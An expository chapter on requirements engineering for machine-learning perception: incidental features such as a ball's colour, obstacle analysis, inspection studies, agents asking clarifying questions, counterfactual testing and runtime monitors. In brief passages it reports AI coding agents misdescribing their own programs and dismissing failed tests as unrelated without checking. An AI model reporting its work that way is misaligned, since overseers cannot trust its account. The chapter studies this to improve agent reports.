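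An abstract requirement can also hide a concrete proxy. Software must work from sensor data, so if the request doesn't specify what to measure, the builder will choose. A person or an AI agent asked to "find the ball" could write a program that searches for green pixels, and someone who read only the request wouldn't notice the substitution. "Find the green ball" at least states the color, so a colleague can question it. AI agents sometimes make such substitutions, like the one that judged whether vendors were American from their names.

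This is a good reason to write the proxy down, but not to make it the whole requirement. A team can state the goal as "find the ball", record that the first version looks for green, and add that this works only where nothing else in view is green. Another builder would then know which part they can change.

### What decides the level

Variation in conditions matters most for a rule about appearance. A rule about colour can keep working on a controlled factory line. On a road, each exception would need another rule, so it soon becomes simpler to use a broader category or a rule about obstacles.

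The more harm a mistake can do, the more effort should go into setting the standard of reliability. Someone can send a robot back out if it misses a ball, but a car that misses a pedestrian may kill them, which justifies setting the standard through experiments with human vision or a calculation from the stopping distance. False alarms also matter if they make the car brake when nobody is there.

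A team that can watch the outcome can more freely start with a crude rule, because it will see when the rule fails. An emergency braking system's failures can stay hidden for years, so its developers need a requirement they can test in advance under many conditions, even if it takes much longer to write.

The right level also depends on who can revise the requirement. A programmer beside the robot can replace a colour range in minutes. A supplier who receives only a list of labels may not know that a label no longer serves its purpose, and a driver cannot retrain the car. The harder a requirement is to revise, the less it should depend on features that may change before it can be updated.

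In Project Fetch, the robot worked in one warehouse, missing a ball did little harm, and the team could see the result and change the code. A colour rule was therefore a reasonable first version, as long as someone tried it on the grass before relying on it. A pedestrian detector for a car sold to the public has to work in many places, a miss can kill someone, and its developers can't easily see each failure or change the code once the car is sold. They would do better to define who counts as a pedestrian, work out the range and accuracy the detector needs from the car's braking, and add a separate requirement for obstacles that fit no category.

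## How can reviewing a specification expose an incidental feature?

A colour rule was a reasonable first version of the ball detector as long as someone thought to test it on the grass. A review can prompt that thought before there is any code to test. The reviewer reads the request together with the examples and tests, and looks for features that the objective doesn't need.

People rarely question a requirement unprompted. The designers studied by Mohanani and colleagues, for example, almost never did. A fixed procedure makes the reviewer question every attribute, including the ones that look harmless.

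### A procedure in six steps

The procedure below combines asking "why?", as in goal modelling, with looking for what could go wrong. None of the studies cited here has tested it as a whole.

1. List every attribute that the specification fixes, including those that come only from the examples, the code or the tests.
2. Ask why each attribute is there.
3. Change the attribute in imagination and ask whether the goal still applies.
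4. If it does, write down the assumption that would justify keeping the attribute.
5. Look for conditions that would make the assumption false.
6. Keep the attribute and record the assumption, generalise the specification so that it no longer needs the attribute, or add a guard that limits the damage when the assumption fails.

Listing the attributes is probably the hardest part, because nobody has written down the ones that come only from the examples. The reviewer has to look through the photographs and ask what they all have in common.

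Lists of typical concerns can help reviewers. In *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025) built a model of the goals a dataset should meet, one of which is to represent the context of use, such as the place, the season and the people involved. They report that the model's requirements matched those of two real projects. In *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026) used a framework of 60 concerns in a project with a Brazilian cybersecurity company, and the participants found the overall approach useful. Neither study compared teams with and without such a list, so it is unclear how many more problems the lists uncover.

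A reviewer can test whether an attribute belongs to the objective by imagining it changed. If the ball were red, the operator would presumably still want it back, so its colour is incidental. The reviewer should also imagine different surroundings, which are easier to forget because the request may not mention them. "Detect the green ball" does not mention the floor, but if all the example photographs were taken on concrete, they limit the specification to concrete floors just as they limit it to green balls.

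### Searching for what breaks an assumption

Obstacle analysis is a systematic way to look for conditions that break an assumption. van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, developed it because first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. An obstacle is a condition under which a goal is not met. Formally, O is an obstacle to a goal G if

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

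{O, Dom} ⊭ false

where Dom again stands for the known properties of the domain. The upper line means that the goal fails whenever O occurs. The lower one means that O doesn't contradict what is known about the domain, so nobody has to plan for something impossible.

Many goals have the form C ⇒ T, meaning that whenever C is true, T is true as well. An analyst can derive obstacles to such a goal as follows:

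- Negate the goal, which gives ◇(C ∧ ¬T): at some time, C is true and T is not.
- Find a condition N that T cannot do without, so that T ⇒ N.
- Replace ¬T with ¬N, which gives the obstacle ◇(C ∧ ¬N).
- Repeat with whatever N itself depends on, until the obstacle is specific enough to deal with.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply this to the textbook version of the Warsaw overrun, in which the software assumes that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels. Wheels can turn only if they are down, not blocked and not aquaplaning. The failure of each condition is an obstacle, so analysts can identify aquaplaning without having to remember an accident.

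The analyst can also check whether a list of obstacles is complete. It is if

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

so that the goal is certain to be met when none of the obstacles occurs. For the wheels, this requires one more fact about the domain, which is that wheels always turn on a moving plane if they are down, free and not aquaplaning. Nobody has a comparable fact about a neural network that detects balls, because no known set of conditions guarantees that it will find one. A reviewer can list obstacles to such a detector but can't show that the list is complete.

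An analyst can use the method without a finished theory of the domain by asking people who know the setting what T depends on and adding each answer to the domain properties. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also offer informal prompts, which are quicker but less accurate. For an agent that relies on information about an object, the analyst asks whether that information could be missing, late or wrong. It might be wrong because the agent confuses two objects of the same kind, such as the two teams' balls. The agent might also draw a wrong inference from correct data, such as concluding that a green patch is a ball.

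One recommendation is to start looking for obstacles with the narrowest goals, those that a single agent can achieve, because obstacles to broad goals are too vague to act on. A programmer can do more with "the detector misses a ball in plain view", which identifies a particular piece of software, than with "the robot fails to bring the ball back".

A team can respond to an obstacle by eliminating it, reducing how often it occurs, or tolerating it. Toleration includes restoring the goal soon after a failure (repair) and limiting the consequences (mitigation). The choice depends on how likely the obstacle is and how much harm it would do. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, treat assessing likelihood and harm as a separate task between identifying obstacles and resolving them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise against choosing a response too early,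 because an obstacle may turn out to block other goals too.

Analysts tried the method on the London ambulance service's dispatching system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report, derived obstacles to them, and compared these with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred, along with many that had not. But the analysts had already read about the failures, so the exercise doesn't show that a team working in 1991 would have found them. The additional obstacles also create work, because someone has to decide whether each one matters.

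### Reviewing "detect the green ball"

Suppose a team is asked to "detect the green ball". It has a folder of photographs, each showing one green ball on a bare floor, and a test made from similar photographs. These details are invented, because Anthropic does not describe the Claude team's photographs. The table lists the attributes, the reasons for them and the imagined changes.

| Attribute | Source | Likely reason | Does the goal still apply if it changes? |
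|---|---|---|---|
| The target is a ball | Request, photographs, test | The operator wants a ball back | No, a jacket would not do |
| The ball is green | Request, photographs, test | It was the team's colour, and green is easy to find | Yes, a red ball would need fetching too |
| The ball lies on bare floor | Photographs, test | The team was working there | Yes, the ball has to end up on the grass |
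| The whole ball is visible | Photographs, test | It makes a clearer picture | Yes, a chair leg may hide part of it |
| Only one ball is in view | Photographs, test | The team had one ball | Yes, the other team's ball may roll past |
| The warehouse lamps are on | Photographs, test | Nobody works in the dark | Probably not, since the robot works only while people are there |

A reviewer who read only the request would have found two of the six attributes, including colour but not the bare floor. The detector failed only when colour and the bare floor mattered at the same time.

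Asking why the robot should detect a green ball leads to the parent goal, which is to bring the ball back to a patch of green artificial grass. This goal puts a green ball on a green surface, so a careful reader could notice the conflict before anyone wrote code. Anthropic names the grass as the destination only for the phase in which people steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. The core task stayed the same in other phases, but it is an inference that the destination did too.

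Obstacle analysis reaches the same point mechanically. Let BallReported mean that the detector reports the ball's correct position. The detector's goal is

BallInView ⇒ BallReported

and its negation is

◇(BallInView ∧ ¬BallReported)

A detector that separates the ball from its background by colour depends on a contrast between the two:

BallReported ⇒ BallContrastsWithBackground

Replacing the unmet goal with the missing contrast gives the obstacle

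◇(BallInView ∧ ¬BallContrastsWithBackground)

The analyst then has to check that this could happen, usually by looking for a scenario where it does. Here the scenario follows from the parent goal, because every successful delivery puts the ball on a green surface.

The next table applies responses from van Lamsweerde and Letier to this obstacle.

| Response | For the ball | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
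| Substitute another goal | Detect balls of any colour | The team needs varied photographs or a ready-made detector |
| Substitute another agent | Find the ball with the robot's lidar | Someone has to get usable data from the lidar |
| Change the domain | Use a red ball or a grey mat | It works only while someone controls both colours |
| Restore the goal | When the ball disappears, step back and look from another angle | The grass may still surround the ball in the image |
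| Mitigate the failure | Keep pushing towards the grass from the ball's last known position | The ball may have rolled away |
| Do nothing | Accept that the robot loses the ball on the grass | The robot may not finish the task |

Changing the domain would have been the easiest response, since Anthropic had assigned the colour arbitrarily. But the detector would have remained just as dependent on colour, so the problem could return in another room. The lidar was less convenient than it might seem. The team without Claude kept one member working on it and got data from it only near the end of the day.

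Another option is to weaken the goal so that the detector only has to find the ball on surfaces that aren't green. This is honest, but van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that the higher-level goals must then change too. The robot's goal might become to bring the ball only to the edge of the grass, and the operator would have to agree to that.

A rewritten requirement that generalises the target and adds a guard could read:

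> Report the position of every beach ball in the camera's view, whatever its colour and whatever it is lying on, including the artificial grass. If more than one ball is in view, select the green one. If the selected ball disappears for more than two seconds, report it as lost and give its last known position. This specification assumes that the warehouse lamps are on, at least half of the ball is visible, and the two teams' balls have different colours.

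The two seconds and the half-visible ball are placeholders for figures the team would have to agree on. Colour is still in the requirement, but only to tell two balls apart after the detector has found them.

This analysis relies on hindsight. A reviewer who didn't know the outcome might have written a table of thirty rows, including the height of the camera, the shadows and the air pressure in the ball, with nothing to mark the floor as important. Linking each row to the parent goal makes the reviewer more likely to notice the floor, because the grass was part of the task and the shadows were not. But the case doesn't show that a review would have used the necessary information, only that it was available.

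### How much do human reviewers find?

Experiments on requirements inspection, in which people read a specification to find its faults, suggest that the method of reading matters. Porter and Votta compared three methods in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Some reviewers had only a general list of fault types. Others all used the same checklist of detailed questions. The rest followed "scenarios", step-by-step procedures that each target one class of fault, so each member of a team could look for a different class.

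Teams of three inspected specifications for a water-level monitor, which had 42 known faults, and a car's cruise control, which had 26. Each member read alone for up to two hours before the team met. Using scenarios raised the share of faults found from 21% to 38% among 18 professional developers and from 35% to 51% among 48 graduate students.

The checklist was no better than the general list. Porter and Votta attribute this to questions that are too general and come with no concrete strategy for answering them, such as "Are the operating conditions complete?" A more concrete instruction would be "Name three surfaces the ball could lie on and compare their colours with the ball's." The experiment did not measure whether reviewers skipped through the checklist, which is a common worry with long ones.

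The professionals' meetings did not help either, because on average they uncovered another 5.0% of the faults but lost 6.7% that a member had already found alone. A team reviewing a detector could therefore have one person examine the target's attributes, another the surroundings and a third the camera, then combine their written lists without dropping anything.

Even with scenarios, the professionals missed most of the faults. Their three scenarios covered inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions. None was devoted to missing information about the environment, the category closest to an unstated assumption about the floor. The specifications were also shorter than most industrial ones and largely in a formal notation, so the percentages may not apply to a one-line request and a folder of photographs.

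### Can language models review requirements?

In *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Compete with Human Requirements Reviewers?*, Seifert, Jöckel and colleagues (2025) repeated an inspection experiment with GPT-4-Turbo in place of students. The model reported few defects, and these rarely matched the sample solution. GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

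A later study, *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026), found the opposite problem. Without any examples, language models found over 98% of the defective requirements, but only about 55% of the requirements they flagged were defective. Adding twelve human-validated examples with their reasoning raised that share to about 70%, and the models still found about 97% of the defective requirements. A person checking a hundred warnings would have to dismiss about 30 false alarms instead of 45. That is still many, and a reviewer who gets used to dismissing warnings may dismiss a correct one.

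People may also inspect requirements less well with a model's help. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, asked 34 students to inspect requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. The students looked for "smells", signs of possible trouble such as vague pronouns, weak verbs and contradictory numbers. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8% higher without ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT did not significantly change how long they took.

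This is weak evidence against AI assistance. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap, the students were novices, and they used models from spring 2025. Students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% in the second session, compared with 7% for those who started with it. Broccia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that early reliance on a model slows learning. Everyone inspected the same game first, so the overall improvement may partly reflect an easier second document.

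A more basic difficulty is that these reviews check for bad wording, and "detect the green ball" is well worded. It is short and definite, and would probably pass a check for all nine smells in the experiment. A coverage review might miss the problem too. According to *Supporting High Level to Low Level Requirements Coverage Reviewing* (2024), standards for safety-critical systems require a check that the low-level requirements cover every aspect of the high-level one. That check is meant to find omissions, so it could easily pass over an extra detail like "green". A human or AI reviewer has to look for unnecessary precision to notice it.

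The studies cited here cover text specifications, including those for control systems and video games. None of them tests reviews of perception requirements, so the claim that similar methods would expose an incidental feature in a set of photographs is an inference.

### Asking before building

An agent that isn't sure whether colour matters can ask. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incompletely specified tasks, estimates that answers to the agents' questions would raise the success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is unclear. But with most of the software frameworks tested, the agents requested information in only 8.5% to 10.7% of cases.

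AI agents may also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who sometimes left out requirements. These omissions were concentrated in tasks that involved finding information, but only two models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of their attempts at such tasks (GPT-6 Astra in 23.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%). Of the 609 questions the agents asked across all models and tasks, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted and 53% were about one the user had already stated.

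An answer can also do harm. In the same test, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and attempts with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Agents tended to ask more questions on harder tasks, which complicates comparisons. Among attempts at the same task, those with a question did better for four models and worse for five.

Asking more often is a poor target for an agent. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask useful questions, measures both how often an agent asks when an instruction is vague and how accurately it judges whether it needs to ask. Methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how accurately they judged this. The trained agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes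 HiL-Bench, a benchmark that penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a useful question about a programming task must have an answer that is likely to affect success and that a typical user can give. "Should the hue range start at 29 or 35?" could affect the detector, but an operator would not know the answer. "What colour would you like the box around the ball to be?" is easy to answer but does not affect whether the robot finds the ball. "Could the ball be a different colour, or lie on something green?" meets both conditions.

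Each question also takes someone's time. *AM-Bench* estimates that clarification would add about 17,800 tokens (word fragments) to the text the agents process when part of the goal is missing. A person who has to answer twenty questions before seeing any result may stop reading them. For most attributes, an agent can record its assumption and continue, asking only about assumptions that are likely to fail or would take a lot of work to correct later. Similarly, Van Lamsweerde and Letier would search for obstacles exhaustively when safety is at stake and less thoroughly for minor goals.

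### When the builder checks its own work

An agent can compare its program with the written specification instead of asking a person. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows how unreliable this can be. Ten agents worked on 73 tasks, each of which involved building a software feature and then extending it over two to ten stages. At every stage, the agent received a requirements document with acceptance criteria. Hidden tests checked the result, but nobody told the agent whether it had passed.

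The agents passed 62.7% of the first stages but completed only 28.5% of the features. The strongest, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of the first stages and completed 49.3% of the features. Many later failures came from errors already in the code. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. The agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so detection was a bigger problem than repair.

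The agents wrote and ran their own tests, but the results said little about whether their work would pass the hidden tests. Work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent's last test passed, and 45.2% of the time when it failed. Covering the whole specification helped only somewhat. Work passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of the stages where the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion, and in 42.1% of those where they exercised only some.

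Wang and colleagues explain that a test can exercise the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result. They examined 60 cases in which the agent had checked every criterion and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. The specification explicitly stated what the agent had got wrong in 34 cases and implied it in another 12. In those cases, the agent had misread or overlooked the information, and its tests repeated the mistake.

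Warnings didn't always help either. The agent finished 367 stages with one of its own tests failing. In 321 of them, it dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present, but it had run the same test on the earlier code to confirm this in only 23 of those 321.

These results concern ordinary software and agents that check themselves, so they don't show how well a separate AI reviewer would do. A second copy of the same model could easily share the builder's assumptions, particularly if it reads the builder's explanation first. The reviewer would probably do better if it were given the parent goal and the photographs and listed the attributes they fix before seeing the code. Using a different model may help too, although two models trained on similar text could both assume that balls lie on bare floors.

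Human reviewers who worked beside the author have the same problem. Everyone on the Claude team had seen the same green ball all day. Working with an AI may also give colleagues fewer chances to ask "why green?". In Project Fetch, the team without Claude asked 44% more questions, according to Anthropic, while members of the Claude team mostly worked in parallel, each with their own assistant. But this compares only two teams, and the one without Claude was also more confused, so it had more to ask about. An outsider who knows the warehouse but not the code, such as the person who laid the grass, might be the most useful reviewer.

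### What an agent should report

A person can review an agent's choice of level only if the agent makes it visible. A finished program and the message "the ball detector works" are not enough, because the programmer's choice of colour is buried in the code. For a detector that looks for green, a useful report would contain entries such as these:

- The program finds the largest green region in each camera frame and reports its centre. It does not check for a ball's shape.
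- The request was to find the ball and did not mention colour. The choice of green comes from the 100 sample photographs, which all show the same green ball, and from the speed of a colour rule.
- The program assumes that nothing else green is in view and that the ball never lies on a green surface.
- All the tests used bare floor under the warehouse lamps. There were no tests on other surfaces or with other balls.
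- If the assumption fails, the program will probably report a wrong position without raising an error.
- One question remains: will the robot have to find the ball on the artificial grass?

The report should describe what the code does rather than what the agent intended, because the two can differ. Codex, for example, described a circle by its position although its program selected circles by size. Each entry therefore needs something a reviewer can check, such as the line that sets the colour range or the folder of test images. If the agent dismisses a failed test, it should include the run that justifies the dismissal, since the agents in FeatureArc rarely had one.

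The open question and the assumption behind it should come before the details of the program, because an operator may read only the first few lines. Someone who has never read code can then answer that the ball has to end up on the grass.

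## How can testing find what the review missed?

An operator who skips the agent's question about the grass can still put the ball there and watch what the robot does. But the operator may not think to try the right surface, so researchers have looked for ways to choose test conditions systematically and trace each failure back to the requirement.

### From a failure to an obstacle

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework called REAL that connects simulation to a KAOS goal model. REAL starts from an observed failure and works back to the condition that caused it, whereas obstacle analysis on paper starts from a goal and looks for conditions that would defeat it.

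The loop starts with a grammar, which is a set of rules for building test scenarios:

⟨scenario⟩ ::= ⟨actor⟩ ⟨environment⟩ ⟨behaviour⟩

Each part of a scenario has a list of permitted values, such as an adult or a child, clear weather or fog, and crossing from the left or the right. A search program combines these values into scenarios, runs them in a simulator and scores the results. It then builds new scenarios from those in which the car hit someone, braked late or braked for no reason.

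Some of these failures do not matter, because nobody meant the system to work in those conditions. REAL therefore keeps a failure only if

D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) = true

Here θ stands for the settings of the scenario and D(θ) for the world they describe. The left-hand condition is that the system violates its requirement in that world. Φ checks that the scenario is physically plausible and inside the operational design domain.

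The engineers then group the remaining failures by what they have in common. If most involve children, they add an obstacle such as "pedestrian too small" to the goal model, under the goal of detecting pedestrians. Finally, they change the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement, and run the scenarios again. A repair can cause new failures, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not guarantee that the loop will end.

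The filter needs as much care as the grammar. If a team had written "bare floor" into the ball detector's operational design domain, the filter Φ would have thrown out every failure on the grass. Someone should therefore compare each exclusion with the parent goal.

### The braking experiments

Bennaceur and colleagues tried REAL on a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional program that brakes when the detector's confidence is high enough. The detector was the small version of YOLOv5, an old YOLO model, trained on a general collection of photographs.

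| What varied | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and place | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Adult or child | Not stated | The detector consistently missed children, and adults fared better |
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 for each of four combinations, per type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance, including with an adult |
| Brightness of clothing | 15 per type of pedestrian | Late braking for at least one brightly dressed adult, and unreliable detection of children |
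| 50% fog | 5 per type of pedestrian | The detector missed every child and was sometimes late with adults |

The researchers sorted the failures by hand into problems of size, of visual contrast and of poor visibility. They then tried several repairs.

Fine-tuning the detector on 1,000 labelled instances of child pedestrians worked best. In the scenarios that had failed before, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100%. However, the training examples were made with the same simulator as the tests, and the study did not test the detector on real children. The detector may have learned what simulated children look like, which would be another incidental feature.

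The researchers also tried a smaller correction, labelling 50 of the failures and briefly retraining the detector on them, but its confidence rose by less than 5% and it went on missing children. A team that retrains its detector on a few photographs of the ball on the grass could also see little improvement.

Switching to a larger version of YOLOv5 raised the standard accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55 but did not stop the failures at short distance. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger model's processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so the delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

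Another repair changed the braking rule instead of the detector, so that the car braked gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 26%. The study does not report how often the new rule caused unnecessary braking, which an earlier change to the detector's thresholds had increased.

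The researchers also revised the requirement. It now specifies the visibility limits within which the system should work, thresholds for speed and confidence, and only graded braking when the detector is unsure. The revision doesn't prevent collisions by itself, but it gives the next tester specific criteria to check.

The evidence comes from one simulated task, with no outside stakeholders and no comparison with a team that worked differently. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that REAL itself caused the improvements, since fine-tuning is a standard technique that any team could have tried. REAL contributes a record of which obstacle each repair addresses.

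### Splitting results by attribute

A team with labelled test images can look for weak spots without a simulator by calculating the score separately for each group of images. Li, Chen and colleagues did this for eight pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023). They added age and gender labels to four sets of street photographs, and used existing skin tone labels in one of them. On average, the detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap was 1.19 points for gender and 0.44 for skin tone.

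The overall gap for gender was small, but the gap at night was larger, with the detectors missing significantly more women than men. Overall scores could hide the failure on the green ball in a similar way. Separate scores for green balls and for balls on grass could both look tolerable if most green balls lay on concrete and most balls on grass were red. Only a table that crosses color with surface would isolate the green ball on the grass.

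The problem with detecting children was also known before the braking experiments. According to *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), all 24 of the best-performing methods it examined missed children more often than adults. The study suggests this may be because children appear less often in the photographs, are smaller, or run, play and bend down more. These causes need different fixes, but splitting the results cannot separate them because ordinary photographs differ in many ways at once.

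### Changing one attribute at a time

A counterfactual test separates such explanations with two inputs that differ in only one chosen attribute. For the ball, someone could fix the camera to a stand, photograph the ball on concrete, then slide a green mat underneath and photograph it again. If the detector repeatedly finds the ball only in the first picture, the mat is responsible. Re-running an agent's program on a new picture, as Luo and colleagues did, can expose a hard-coded answer, but a matched pair also identifies the feature that matters.

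Image-editing software makes such pairs quickly. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) uses it to test segmentation models by changing an object's surface pattern, surroundings or material. Some edits change the correct answer, so the tester has to decide what the objective covers before scoring the result. For example, if an edit makes a ball look like glass, the robot may no longer be supposed to push it.

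Editing software can also change parts of an image that the tester meant to leave alone. To catch this, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region that should change, then checks for enough change inside it and very little outside. Without that check, a tester might attribute a failure to the grass when a distorted ball caused it.

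*FACTOR* (2026) tests object detectors with less computation. It changes brightness, contrast, blur, noise, texture and weather together in a single altered image, so the detector has to run only once more. A different result shows that the detector is sensitive to at least one of these changes, but not which one.

### A test for the ball

A small test for the ball detector could combine three attributes:

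- Colour of the ball: green, red or blue.
- Surface: bare concrete, green artificial grass or a red mat.
- Lighting: all the warehouse lamps on, or half of them off.

That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, or cells. The team includes the red mat, a background the robot will never need to handle, to tell whether a detector has trouble with grass specifically or with any background that matches the ball.

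| Where the detector fails | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Red and blue balls on every surface | It looks for green |
| Green balls on the grass and red balls on the red mat | It needs a contrast between the ball and its background |
| Balls of every colour on the grass | Something about the grass itself, such as its texture, confuses it |
| Any ball when half the lamps are off | Its colour range or training examples assume bright light |

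The number of runs per cell depends on how rare a failure the team wants to find. If the detector's failure rate in a cell is f, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ, as with the 300 clean passes on bare floor. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when f is 10%, the team needs 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4, so the team needs 29 runs.

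| Failure rate in a cell | Runs needed per cell | Runs for all 18 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 36 |
| 50% | 5 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 522 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,382 |

By the same formula, if a system fails 10% of the time, the 15 runs per configuration in the braking experiments had a 79% chance of including at least one failure, and the five runs in fog had a 41% chance. Anthropic ran three trials of each task in the 2026 repeat of Project Fetch, which would give a 27% chance, although those trials were mainly meant to measure speed.

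522 runs at two minutes each would take more than 17 hours, too long for a team with one day. But a bad proxy usually fails most of the time in the wrong conditions, so two runs per cell would probably have exposed the reliance on colour. The team could then spend 29 runs on the green ball on the grass, the cell that every successful delivery passes through. It would have to move the ball and the camera between runs to keep them independent.

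Each new attribute multiplies the number of runs. Testing three distances as well would raise the total to 54 cells and 1,566 runs. Testers can reduce the work by choosing cells so that every pair of values appears together at least once, which takes only nine of the original 18 cells. This selection always includes a green ball on grass, but it could miss a failure that occurs only with a green ball on grass in dim light.

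### Conditions nobody listed

If bare floor is the only surface in a scenario grammar, the search program will never put the ball on grass, however many scenarios it generates. The person who writes the grammar may well be the one who overlooked the grass in the review, so testing can miss some of the same things. Bennaceur and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim to find every failure. Their grammar would need new entries to cover a pedestrian who falls over or a dog that runs into the road.

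Testing can catch some of what the review missed because a test run can include conditions its designer did not plan. When the simulated car failed to handle an adult at short distance, the researchers suspected background clutter, which they had not set out to vary. They then made their assumptions about visual contrast more explicit.

Teams can make such accidents more likely. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, engineers at the car supplier Bosch, argue that it is practically impossible to list every relevant property of an open road. They suggest recording in varied real conditions, where details nobody specified will differ by chance, rather than only on a test track or in a simulator. Someone could kick the ball around the warehouse for half an hour while the camera records, then check the frames in which the detector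 lost it.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Software can also suggest attributes that the team has not considered. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that investigates which visual features a vision model relies on. Running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SAIA proposes a feature the model might rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and looks at the model's scores. It then checks its conclusion on new images generated with and without the feature. If the scores do not differ as predicted, it starts again, for up to ten rounds.

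SAIA found that a version of YOLOv8 for driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This is worrying because it must also detect people who cross elsewhere. SAIA did not need a list of suspect features in advance to find this reliance.

To measure SAIA's reliability, the researchers built 130 test models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. SAIA described these dependencies better than earlier methods, but had difficulty with combinations. It identified both features in four of the five models that needed two features together, but in only one of the five that responded to either of two features, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It also did less well on dependencies that contradict common associations, and the researchers suspect that the language model's learned associations limit what it tests for. The agent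 might therefore miss the same things as the review, such as a ball on grass instead of a floor.

Another approach looks inside the model instead of testing its responses. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, extract a network of concepts from a vision transformer, a common type of image model, and use the network's statistics to flag suspicious connections without human labels. To check that the network reflects how the model works, they suppressed the ten concepts most strongly linked to each class. In one model, CLIP, accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while suppressing random concepts did not reduce it. Weakening shortcuts for individual images also beat existing methods by 11% on Waterbirds, a standard test in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also suggests likely shortcuts in a trained model without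 retraining it.

These tools can still miss rare cases. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy, which makes a heat map of the pixels behind each decision and groups similar maps to reveal different strategies. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with datasets where very few images broke the misleading pattern. A folder with no photographs of balls on grass is an extreme case, because no images in it break the pattern.

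A suggested shortcut also needs confirmation, because a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found ten suspicious patterns in a training set for text classifiers, then edited each one out of sample sentences to see whether the predictions changed. The BERT model relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa relied on six. Two ball detectors trained on the same green photographs could differ in the same way. A person still has to decide whether a confirmed feature is incidental, since SAIA reports what a model relies on and leaves that judgement to its users.

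### Checking the assumptions in use

However thorough the tests, the surroundings can change after a team puts a detector into use. A runtime monitor watches for signs that its answers are no longer trustworthy. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors for a detector that finds runways in images taken during landing:

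- One checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operational design domain.
- One compared simple properties of each image, such as brightness and colour saturation, with those of the training images.
- One looked for unusual activity inside the detector.

The detector made errors on about 20% of 2,212 simulated images. Together the monitors rejected nearly half of the images with errors, but they also rejected another 31% of the 2,212 images, all of which the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this too many false alarms for a safety-critical system.

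For the ball, a saturation monitor trained on photographs of bare concrete would probably react when bright green grass filled the picture. That would make a silent failure visible, but the robot would stop just before finishing its task. The team would have to give it something to do next, such as switching to another detection method or calling the operator. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) similarly requires an automated car to recognise that it has left its operational design domain and then carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk. If the monitoring data contradict the designers' assumptions, the designers may have to revise those assumptions or change the sensors.

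A monitor for stated conditions can check only what someone has written down. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explains that vision-language models can recognise many conditions from on-board images without special training. This makes it easier to add conditions. A monitor could check whether the ball is on something of its own colour, for example, but only if someone thought to include that condition.

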